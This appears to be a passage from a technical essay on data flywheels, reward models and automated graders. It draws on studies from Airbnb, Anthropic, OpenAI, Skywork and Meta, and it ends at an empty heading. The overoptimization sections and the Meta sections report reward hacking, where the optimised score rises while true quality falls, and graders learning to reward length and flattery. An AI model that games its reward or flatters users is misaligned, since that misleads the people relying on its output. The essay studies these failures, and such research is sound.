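# Data flywheels for automated graders: whether collected human judgments steadily make them more reliable

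## How human judgments train an automated grader

An automated grader is a model that judges the inputs or outputs of another AI system in place of a person. It may block a dangerous request, score two draft answers, or mark a finished answer right or wrong. Developers use graders because AI systems produce far more text than people can read. The grader's standards come from human judgments, recorded as labels, scores, preferences between two answers, and corrections. A data flywheel is a loop in which using a system produces these judgments, the judgments improve the grader or the system, and using the improved version produces more judgments.

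The flywheel image comes from business writing. In *Turning the Flywheel*, Collins says Amazon adopted his flywheel idea in 2001, after the dot-com bust, and described the drivers of its growth as a wheel that gathers momentum. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect*, a management-science paper, applies the idea to machine learning, where customers adopt a product, their data improve it, and the improvement brings more customers.

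### One turn of the loop

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flywheel at Airbnb. When a customer writes in, a chatbot searches help documents and past cases, picks the most relevant items and drafts two replies. Support staff then decide what the customer gets.

In the pilot, 40 staff members each judged about 11 cases a day alongside their normal work, more than 5,000 in total. For each case they recorded which reply was better and by how much, whether they used it and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what knowledge the system had missed. Each of these four judgments took a median of one to two minutes.

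A human expert and a language model then each compared the staff member's judgments with the reply that person had sent. This catches contradictions, such as preferring reply A but sending reply B, or advising a customer on cancellation while marking the cancellation policy irrelevant. An automated filter then removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies. With the filter, the retrained search found 70.8% of the relevant documents among its top 75 results, compared with 67.0% without it, but the helpfulness of the replies hardly changed.

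Airbnb retrained all three models on a mix of old and new judgments and tested them on the 10% of judgments it had held out by date. The search found 70.8% of relevant documents, up from 63.4% before the pilot, and the helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. The retrained models then go back into service, where staff judge their replies. A full update took weeks, down from three months under the old spreadsheet-based process.

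After testing a new version, someone has to decide whether it is better than the old one before releasing it. *Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph on machines that act in the physical world, makes this decision the last step in its formula for one turn of a flywheel: collect, curate, train, accept. The team accepts a candidate only if it beats the old version on held-out tests. But a team that tries enough candidates ends up with one that happens to suit those particular test cases, so *Physical AI* recommends refreshing the test set from time to time and reserving a final set for reporting.

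The choice of cases also affects what a test can measure. Airbnb's staff judged cases from their ordinary workload. Yan, in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, advises teams to label problem outputs first and aim for an even split of passes and failures. This is a good way to find faults, but the raw failure rate in such a set doesn't measure how often the system fails, because the team chose the split. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a system is right by sorting outputs into groups by the model's stated confidence, sampling at random within each group and weighting the groups by size. In their simulations with 200 labels on GPT-5.5's exam answers, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more labels, and 4.56 when every group got the same number.

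Airbnb's loop retrains the chatbot but not the graders. Two of the graders helped score helpfulness: a small language model that Airbnb had trained on staff preferences, and GPT-4 with seven yes-or-no prompts. Each agreed with Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time. Airbnb could use the same loop to update the graders by changing only its target. It would use new preferences to retrain the small model or find where GPT-4's prompts need rewriting, and use the held-out test to measure how often the graders agree with experts.

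### Judgments on inputs and judgments on outputs

People can judge whether a request to a system is harmful, out of scope, or too hard for the cheaper model. They can also judge the system's output, including whether an answer is correct, which of two answers is better, and whether anybody used the answer.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of judgment in NVIDIA's internal assistant, where a routing model sends each employee's question to one of seven specialised components. In three months users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down, which is a judgment on outputs. The team traced 26 of these (5.25%) to bad routing. For instance, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. Correcting the route is a judgment on the input, and it can train a router directly. The team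 fine-tuned a router about a tenth the size of the old one, which kept accuracy at 96% and cut the delay by 70%, so the reported gain was in cost and speed more than in correctness.

The 495 complaints were also a small sample. The assistant handled around 2,000 questions a week, so the complaints covered roughly 2% of its traffic. Shukla and colleagues add that users seldom rate answers, are more likely to complain than to praise, and often give no reason or the wrong one.

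A label for whether a request is harmful stays valid when the chatbot changes, while a label for whether it is too hard may not, because difficulty depends on the chatbot. But labels on requests can't teach a grader whether an answer was right. That requires judgments on outputs, which cover the answers the current system gives. A new version makes new mistakes, and the old judgments may contain few examples of them.

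Different questions about the same output can also have conflicting answers. When Airbnb trained its reply-writing model on replies that staff clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Restricting the training data to preferred replies that staff had also used gave 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for citations.

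### Three kinds of grader

A trained classifier sorts cases into categories. People label examples with terms such as "harmful" or "correct", and training adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit those labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models with human preferences, describes classifiers that take a problem and a worked solution and estimate the probability that the final answer is right. Each example needs only its own label, not a comparison with another answer.

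A reward model gives each answer a single number. It usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has picked the better one. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give about 95%, and equal scores give 50%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. When they pick B, training narrows the gap between the scores or reverses their order.

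Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A reward model therefore has no built-in pass mark. Its scores rank answers to one prompt, and anyone using it as a filter must set a threshold with separate judgments of what is acceptable. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking, and they show that ordinary binary classifiers can also do this.

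*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's strong assumptions: preferences are never circular, one number captures quality, and it doesn't matter who the annotator is. In practice, people often violate them. An expert who values accuracy and a customer who values brevity may rank the same two answers in opposite order, and a single score can only be a compromise between their preferences. Developers commonly train the judged system to raise this score, which can lead to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

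A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions and no retraining. A well-known prompt, which the textbook reproduces, instructs the model to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard their order and length, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The grader's owners can improve it by using human judgments to decide which instructions or examples to change, although people's own standards may shift as they review more outputs (criteria drift). According to the textbook, prompted judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on the usual tests of reward models.

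### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Teams usually test a grader by counting how often its verdict matches a person's. That number equals accuracy only if the person is always right. Take a yes/no task, let *a* be the share of cases that the grader gets right and *h* the share that the human labels get right, and suppose that the two err independently. Grader and label match when both are right, with probability *ah*. They also match when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. So

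agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

| True accuracy of the grader | Agreement if labels are 80% correct | Agreement if labels are 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.941 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

When 80% of labels are correct, a grader with 95% accuracy agrees with them 77% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy agrees 79.4% of the time. The second grader makes one-fifth as many errors, but its measured agreement is only 2.4 points higher. If each grader gets its own random sample, it takes about 2,400 judged cases per grader for that gap to reach two standard errors. Running both graders on the same cases reduces this to a few hundred, but the gap still looks trivial to anyone who doesn't know *h*. By this formula, Airbnb's graders, with their 80% agreement, could be 80% accurate if the experts were always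 right, or 100% accurate if the experts were right 80% of the time.

A second human judge helps to estimate *h*. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring AI agents on reasoning tasks, compared two people's labels of the agents' errors with those of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The two people's labels matched on 86.8% of 714 yes/no decisions, and the model's labels matched theirs on 88.0% on average. If the two people were equally accurate and all errors were independent, each person would be right about 93% of the time and the model about 94%. A perfect grader would then agree with each person about 93% of the time. These estimates depend on the independence assumption, which is doubtful where some cases are harder for everyone.

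When a grader shares the errors in its test labels, its measured agreement with them overstates its accuracy. A grader that copied every mistake in labels that are 80% correct would show 100% agreement but be right 80% of the time. The risk is greatest when training and test labels come from the same source. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) notes that its held-out labels carry the same kind of error as its training labels. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) corrects a grader's measured accuracy for disagreement between human and machine-written labels, but the correction assumes that the errors are unrelated.

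Label noise does not always limit a grader's accuracy. *TamilEOT* (2026), a project on detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone line has finished talking, estimated from 197 clips that its test labels were 97.1% correct. Its best model scored 86.13%, so it could gain about 11 points before label errors limited its score. Label noise matters more as graders improve, so it becomes a problem for flywheels that have been working well.

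When most answers are correct, accuracy can make a grader look better than it is, even if it is measured against perfect labels. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the exam questions in Choi and colleagues' study correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been 80.54% accurate while catching no mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 judged those answers with 84% accuracy, but it separated right answers from wrong ones so poorly that using it to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample by hand. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model on that exam saved any human labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a comparison of language models as labellers of online conversations, reports that the labeller that agreed best with people was not always the one that distorted the research findings least, so which cases a grader gets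 wrong can matter more than how many.

### What it means for the flywheel to work

People who report that a flywheel works may mean that the grader's agreement with a fixed set of held-out labels rises from round to round. This is the easiest claim to check, but any flaw in the labels also weakens the claim.

Becoming more reliable can also mean keeping up with a changing system. Users ask new things, policies change, and the system being graded is replaced. Success may then mean that the grader's reliability on new cases stays level when it would have fallen without updates. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models that were not updated lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years, even with access to retrieved documents.

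The claim may instead be that the product improves, whether or not the grader does. At Airbnb, human annotators preferred the retrained chatbot's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old one's in 33%, and staff's adoption rate for its replies rose by 4.5%. These results are fair evidence about the product, though they come from one short pilot and one before-and-after comparison. They don't show whether Airbnb's graders improved, because Zhao and colleagues report the graders' agreement with experts only once.

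Only results from many rounds can show momentum in any of these senses. One question is whether returns shrink, so that each additional thousand judgments improves the grader less than the last. Another is whether rising scores can mislead the people running the loop because the labels or ratings used to compute those scores have gone wrong. A third is whether more judging and retraining can remove residual failures, the rare errors that survive many rounds, or at least show that they are gone.

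## Scaling experiments: what each further judgment buys

Researchers measure how quickly the benefit of additional judgments shrinks by training the same grader on increasingly large samples and testing each version on the same held-out cases. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible in a working flywheel, because the product, its users and the human judges all change at once.

### Accuracy rises with the logarithm of the data

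*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early flywheel at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The team trained reward models on these choices, then used the reward models to train the assistant. In the last phase, which ran for about five weeks, the team retrained the reward models and the assistant roughly once a week and had crowdworkers judge the new assistant's replies.

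The scaling measurement used about 96,000 helpfulness choices from before the weekly updates. The reward models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model saw every choice only once, so its accuracy partway through training indicates roughly what a smaller dataset would have given. Bai and colleagues fitted the results with

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(*P* / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(*D* / 80,000)

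where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of choices. "Accuracy" here is how often the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that the crowdworker had picked, so strictly speaking it is agreement.

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. Machine-learning papers usually use the natural logarithm, which would mean that doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point, and ten times the data adds about 3.5 points. With base 10, the gains would be 0.45 and 1.5 points. Either way, each doubling adds as much as the one before but takes twice as many new judgments. With natural logarithms, another thousand choices add 0.14 points to a grader trained on 10,000 and 0.02 points to one trained on 80,000. Going from 72% to 80% would take about 17 million choices, if the formula held that far beyond the data it is based on.

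This pattern may not hold even on other datasets of ordinary size. When the same team trained reward models on comparisons of text summaries, the curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple trend fitted them.

Label noise hides part of these gains. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only 63% of about 320 test pairs. If both groups were equally accurate and made errors independently, a one-point gain in a grader's measured agreement with the crowdworkers would correspond to a gain of about two points in its true accuracy. This estimate is rough at best, because some pairs have no right answer.

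Replies from a better assistant are also harder to grade. Bai and colleagues found that the grader's accuracy dropped when both replies in a pair had high scores. Good replies are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them. This was one reason for the weekly updates, which supplied judgments on the kind of replies the latest assistant wrote. Crowdworkers preferred the assistants from the weekly loop to those trained only on the older data, although Bai and colleagues caution that the quality of the crowdworkers probably also improved during the project.

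### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more data by drawing on votes that people had already cast on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and counted the one with more net upvotes as preferred. This gave about 15 million pairs, on which they trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They then measured the models' loss, which is the Bradley–Terry training penalty averaged over the test pairs, on 12 sets of cases from other sources.

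Three of the test sets contain planted flaws, such as a factual error slipped into a good answer or a polished answer to the wrong question. On these sets, the loss fell as a power law for models of every size, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. Earlier graders were weak on such cases. One of Bai and colleagues' test pairs put an honest "I don't know" next to a fluent account of US presidential elections with wrong figures, and their reward models scored the wrong account much higher. *WorldPM* suggests that too little training data may have caused this weakness.

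On the six test sets with checkable answers, which cover coding, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, more data helped mainly the largest model. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 1.5-billion model did not improve on any.

The remaining three sets cover matters of taste. Their labels come from visitors to the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, from trained annotators (the HelpSteer2 dataset) and from GPT-4. More data didn't help on any of them at any model size, and the loss levelled off early or rose.

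Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the reason. Early in training, their model relied heavily on length. It ranked 82% of pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. More data raised its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and barely changed it on the others. A grader that has stopped rewarding length will score lower on a test if the people or the GPT-4 model that labeled it favored long answers.

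To test whether style explained why more training data didn't help, Wang and colleagues measured how the two answers in each test pair differed in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They then fitted a weighted sum of these differences and the reward model's score difference to the labels. The loss of this combined score didn't fall as the training data grew, so style was not the whole explanation. Correcting for style did reveal an advantage of the 72-billion-parameter model over the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, so style had obscured a benefit of model size. Wang and colleagues call the lack of benefit from more data an open question.

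The HelpSteer2 results also count against the style explanation, because more data brought no improvement even though correcting for style barely changed the results. The fit rescales the model's scores, so general overconfidence should not be raising the loss either. Without that rescaling, a model that became surer without changing its rankings would be penalized more whenever people disagreed with it. A simpler possibility is that forum voters and people who rate chatbots want partly different things, which is close to what Wang and colleagues suspect. More forum votes would then teach a grader little about what chatbot users like.

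The point at which extra data stops helping also depends on a benchmark's instructions. Wang and colleagues had a small language model write 256 replies to each prompt, used their reward model to pick one, and scored the picks on two automated benchmarks. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told to choose the best output from a human point of view, the 72-billion-parameter reward model's picks scored highest after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the instructions call for concise answers, scores kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

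### Overoptimization

A grader's accuracy matters mostly because it affects the system being judged. Developers use a reward model to train the system to score higher (reinforcement learning), and often also for best-of-*N* sampling, in which the system writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it, and searching harder for high scores finds more answers of both kinds.

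Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores. Because the large model could score any answer, they could track its "true" score alongside the smaller model's score.

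They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized system and the original. For each answer from the optimized system, take the logarithm of its probability under that system divided by its probability under the original, and average over answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*N* sampling it is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which comes to 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-*N* sampling followed

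*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at first and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and then declines, while the small grader's score keeps rising. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed a similar formula, *d*(α − β log *d*). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula after seeing results up to *N* = 1,000, and it also fit later results up to *N* = 60,000 that they had not used to choose it.

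Random error in the grader explains only part of the gap. If the grader's score were the true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, then on average half of any rise in the score would be real and half would be noise. The true quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the small graders' errors must have been more harmful than this kind of noise.

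Training reward models on more comparisons raised the true scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the true score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times left it unchanged.

Bai and colleagues found signs of the same problem with labels from real people. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized an assistant against one of them. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the assistant higher than the other did. This check can miss mistakes that both models learned from the same crowdworkers. In the weekly project, crowdworkers who compared successive versions of the assistant directly also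 found less improvement than the reward model had predicted.

### The square-root-logarithm law

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula linking the true score to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the gain in quality grows in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons used to train the grader. *K* is the divergence budget, the furthest the developer lets the system move from its starting point, measured in KL divergence.

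They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability *p*, the overlap parameter, so a larger *p* means that judgments made for one prompt are more useful for others. Let Δ be the average quality of the answers that the optimized system gives, minus the average when it chooses blindly. Then, with natural logarithms,

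Δ ≤ σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

*M* limits the gain because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. Choosing any other answer gains nothing on average, since the grader has no information about it. At most about 2*pM* of the compared answers are suitable, and the grader can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of *m* draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, no more than σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean, because the tail thins so quickly that a slightly better maximum takes many times more draws.

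The limit from *K* is similar. A divergence of *K* is roughly like choosing the best of *e*^*K* answers, which by the same reasoning gains at most σ√(2*K*). The formal proof shows that Δ ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive *t*. This bound is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

The lower of the two limits applies. A developer should therefore let *K* grow with the logarithm of the data, because a smaller budget gives up some of the gain the comparisons could support and a larger one risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues also analyze a simple scheme that ranks a group of about √(2*M*) answers by comparing every pair. When both limits are large, its gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper bound.

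Suppose that *K* is large enough not to matter and that *p* = 1. For a thousand comparisons, √log *M* is √6.91, or 2.63. For a million, it is √13.82, or 3.72. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.4. (The full bound, with 1 + 2*pM* inside the logarithm, gives 1.38.) Multiplying it by 1.4 again would take a trillion comparisons.

The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each number of comparisons, *M*, they recorded the highest true gain that best-of-*N* sampling reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation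 in that gain, compared with 80.3% for the square root of *M* and 57.1% for *M* itself.

Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, however, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two forms for that model. The square-root form did significantly better for the larger reward models trained on noiseless labels. When the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the trend persisted, but plain log *M* fitted the smallest model slightly better. The results therefore support steeply shrinking returns much more strongly than they support this exact formula.

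The law describes how much the optimized system's answers improve, as scored by the 70-billion-parameter model. It doesn't describe the grader's accuracy, so it can't be compared with Bai and colleagues' percentage points. The model standing in for people also had one fixed standard, whereas people disagree with each other and change their minds. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

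Their proof also assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are good. In a flywheel, each round's pairs come from a system that earlier rounds have improved, and that system may write answers the original would almost never have written. The law is therefore better evidence about returns within one round than across many.

### Careful judgments and plentiful ones

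All these formulas treat all judgments as equally valuable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of producing judgments. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models.

The first stage of this checking was a flywheel for a grader that ran for eight rounds. Annotators verified a set of pairs under a strict protocol. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-verified ones. The pipeline then fetched eight similar pairs from a pool of unchecked data for each test pair the reward model got wrong, and fewer for each one it got right, depending on how unsure the model was. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human verdicts. This stage produced about a million pairs,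 and a later, fully automatic stage supplied the rest.

In an early version of the dataset, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the reward model the team started with, but adding checked pairs improved the results at every stage. About 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of that version, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

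Liu and colleagues reran the first round with parts of the checking removed to find out which parts mattered. Letting language models filter the new pairs without human examples raised the average score over several benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-verified pairs raised it by 0.9 points compared with leaving them out.

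The care put into each human judgment also made a large difference. The starting model scored 71.0. Human judgments raised the score to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and guidelines for judging it, and to 74.2 under the full protocol, which also required them to look up facts in a search engine and have code executed. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, on similar sets of pairs. Judgments under the full protocol presumably take longer, so the advantage per hour of work is smaller than the advantage per judgment. The results come from a single round, because the team found it infeasible to repeat the whole process.

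Skywork's results weaken the case that the flat curves in *WorldPM* reflect a limit on how well models can learn taste. One of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models agreed with Chatbot Arena voters on 77.3% of test pairs, while no earlier open reward model in the main comparison exceeded 64.2%. Better checking of Skywork's training pairs may explain the improvement, or those pairs may resemble chatbot conversations more than *WorldPM*'s forum posts do.

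Very few new judgments are sometimes enough if a grader has already learned from many earlier ones. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, treat each person's taste as a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions. Learning those functions takes a large dataset from many people. After that, a new user answers only 10 to 20 questions, because the system just has to estimate that person's weights and it picks the questions about which it is most uncertain. In a test with real users, the personalised replies beat GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time.

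### Old tests and new ones

Most claims that reward models are improving rest on shared benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used one, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. Top scores soon passed 90%. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the high scores reflected fewer independent advances than they seemed to.

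*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original benchmark.

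The new format, which compares the right answer with three wrong ones instead of one, accounts for part of that drop. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1 on the old benchmark and 76.5 on the new one. If it ranked the right answer above any one wrong answer 95.1% of the time and its errors were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three 86% of the time. On this estimate, the format explains about half of the model's drop, and harder and less familiar cases would have to explain the rest.

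The table gives some of the scores that Liu and colleagues report. The last column is for RM-Bench, which tests whether an answer's style keeps a grader from judging its substance correctly.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 71.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 56.3 | 72.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 |
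| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 72.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 |

Large score differences between graders on RewardBench mostly carry over to RewardBench 2, but small ones often don't. InternLM2 scores 1.2 points higher than OffsetBias on RewardBench but 8.5 points lower on RewardBench 2. If a data flywheel raised a grader's score by one point on a fixed test, the team running it would have little reason to expect the same gain on new cases.

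New benchmarks can also become less useful as tests when they are used for development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which adds written guidance to prompted judges, develops the guidance on 500 cases from RewardBench 2 and tests it on 1,263 others. The test cases stay unseen, but the guidance may still work better on them than on other material because they come from the same benchmark.

A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues find that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-*N* sampling. The scores predict reinforcement learning results less well, because even a top-scoring reward model can lead to much worse performance when it and the assistant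 were built from different base models.

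## Meta's social chatbots: fifteen rounds of judging and retraining

Meta was already retraining reward models on regular batches of fresh judgments for *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote prompts, picked the better of two answers and recorded how much better it was. They delivered 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, for a total of about 1.4 million. As the chat model improved, its answers became less like those the reward models had learned from, which can make a reward model's accuracy drop quickly. The team therefore collected new comparisons on the latest chat model before each round of training. It held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test, and accuracy was still rising with more data at the end.

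From 2024 Meta ran a similar loop on a public product. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and chat with them, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind those characters. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how many people chat and how much. Nobody can calculate how engaging a reply will be, so the team trained graders to estimate it.

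### Choosing chats and judging them

The product generates millions of chats, far more than annotators can read. Automatic filters first remove those that raise safety or privacy concerns. A language model then converts each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and the sampler drops prompts whose embeddings are close together. Finally, quotas require that at least 10% of the sample be first turns of conversations and that no single character supply more than 3%. The team also balances languages, regions, conversation lengths and users' purposes.

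Annotators judge chats in two ways. In static annotation, they read an existing conversation and judge the last reply, or compare two candidates for it. In interactive annotation, they chat with the character and judge its replies turn by turn. In both, they may rank replies by how engaging they are, answer questions about quality, or rewrite a poor reply. The questions changed as new faults appeared, but annotators were asked throughout whether the reply refuses a harmless request and whether it repeats a stock phrase. In separate sessions, annotators mildly provoke a character to see whether it departs from its description.

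Before training, the team discards pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis. Otherwise a grader could learn to reward length or emojis, as the reward models trained on forum votes learned to reward length.

### Two reward models and five user signals

The team trains two reward models on the comparisons, both starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The pointwise model scores one reply at a time and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairwise model takes two replies together, in random order so that position doesn't indicate which is better, and estimates the better one. Because the pairwise model can't score a single reply, the team uses only the pointwise model to train the chatbot, but uses both to compare versions.

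The team first uses the pointwise model to build a fine-tuning set. A language model writes several replies to a prompt from recent traffic, and the highest-scoring reply goes into the set if its score passes a threshold. The team then fine-tunes the chatbot on this set, and on preference pairs for urgent fixes, before training it further by reinforcement learning against the pointwise scores.

This last step works best on prompts that the chatbot finds difficult. The team first picked prompts whose replies had low average scores, but this gave four times too many role-play and romantic chats, because long conversations got lower scores whatever the quality of the replies. Bradley–Terry scores only rank replies to the same prompt, so their averages can't be compared across prompts. Picking prompts whose replies had widely varying scores worked better.

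The team also trained other graders, mostly classifiers with 8 billion parameters, to estimate how likely a user is to continue the chat within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. These signals cost nothing to collect. In a small study, the classifiers for continuing and for thumbs-up gave broadly the same ranking of versions as the preference model. The team still used only these two, and only as extra scores when choosing replies for fine-tuning, not in reinforcement learning.

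Nie and colleagues give four reasons. Users often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the classifier favors long answers over useful questions. They also tend to react at the end of a conversation, during the thanks and good-nights, which teaches the classifier to favor flattery, a problem OpenAI had already found in ChatGPT. The share of positive reactions varies between activities such as romantic role play and image requests, so a classifier can predict reactions by recognizing the activity without judging the reply. The classifier also gives too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

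A separate experiment at Meta used such a signal in reinforcement learning. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict heart reactions to the Meta AI assistant. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of replies, often to close a conversation. The reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts predicted the change in heart reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the assistant, none of which Meta had trained directly to earn hearts.

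They then trained three assistants that gave this score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell more at 0.3. Too much weight on hearts also led to needless farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also gave lower scores to proper refusals, because people rarely give hearts to replies that refuse them, and filtering its training data hardly helped.

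### How a version gets accepted

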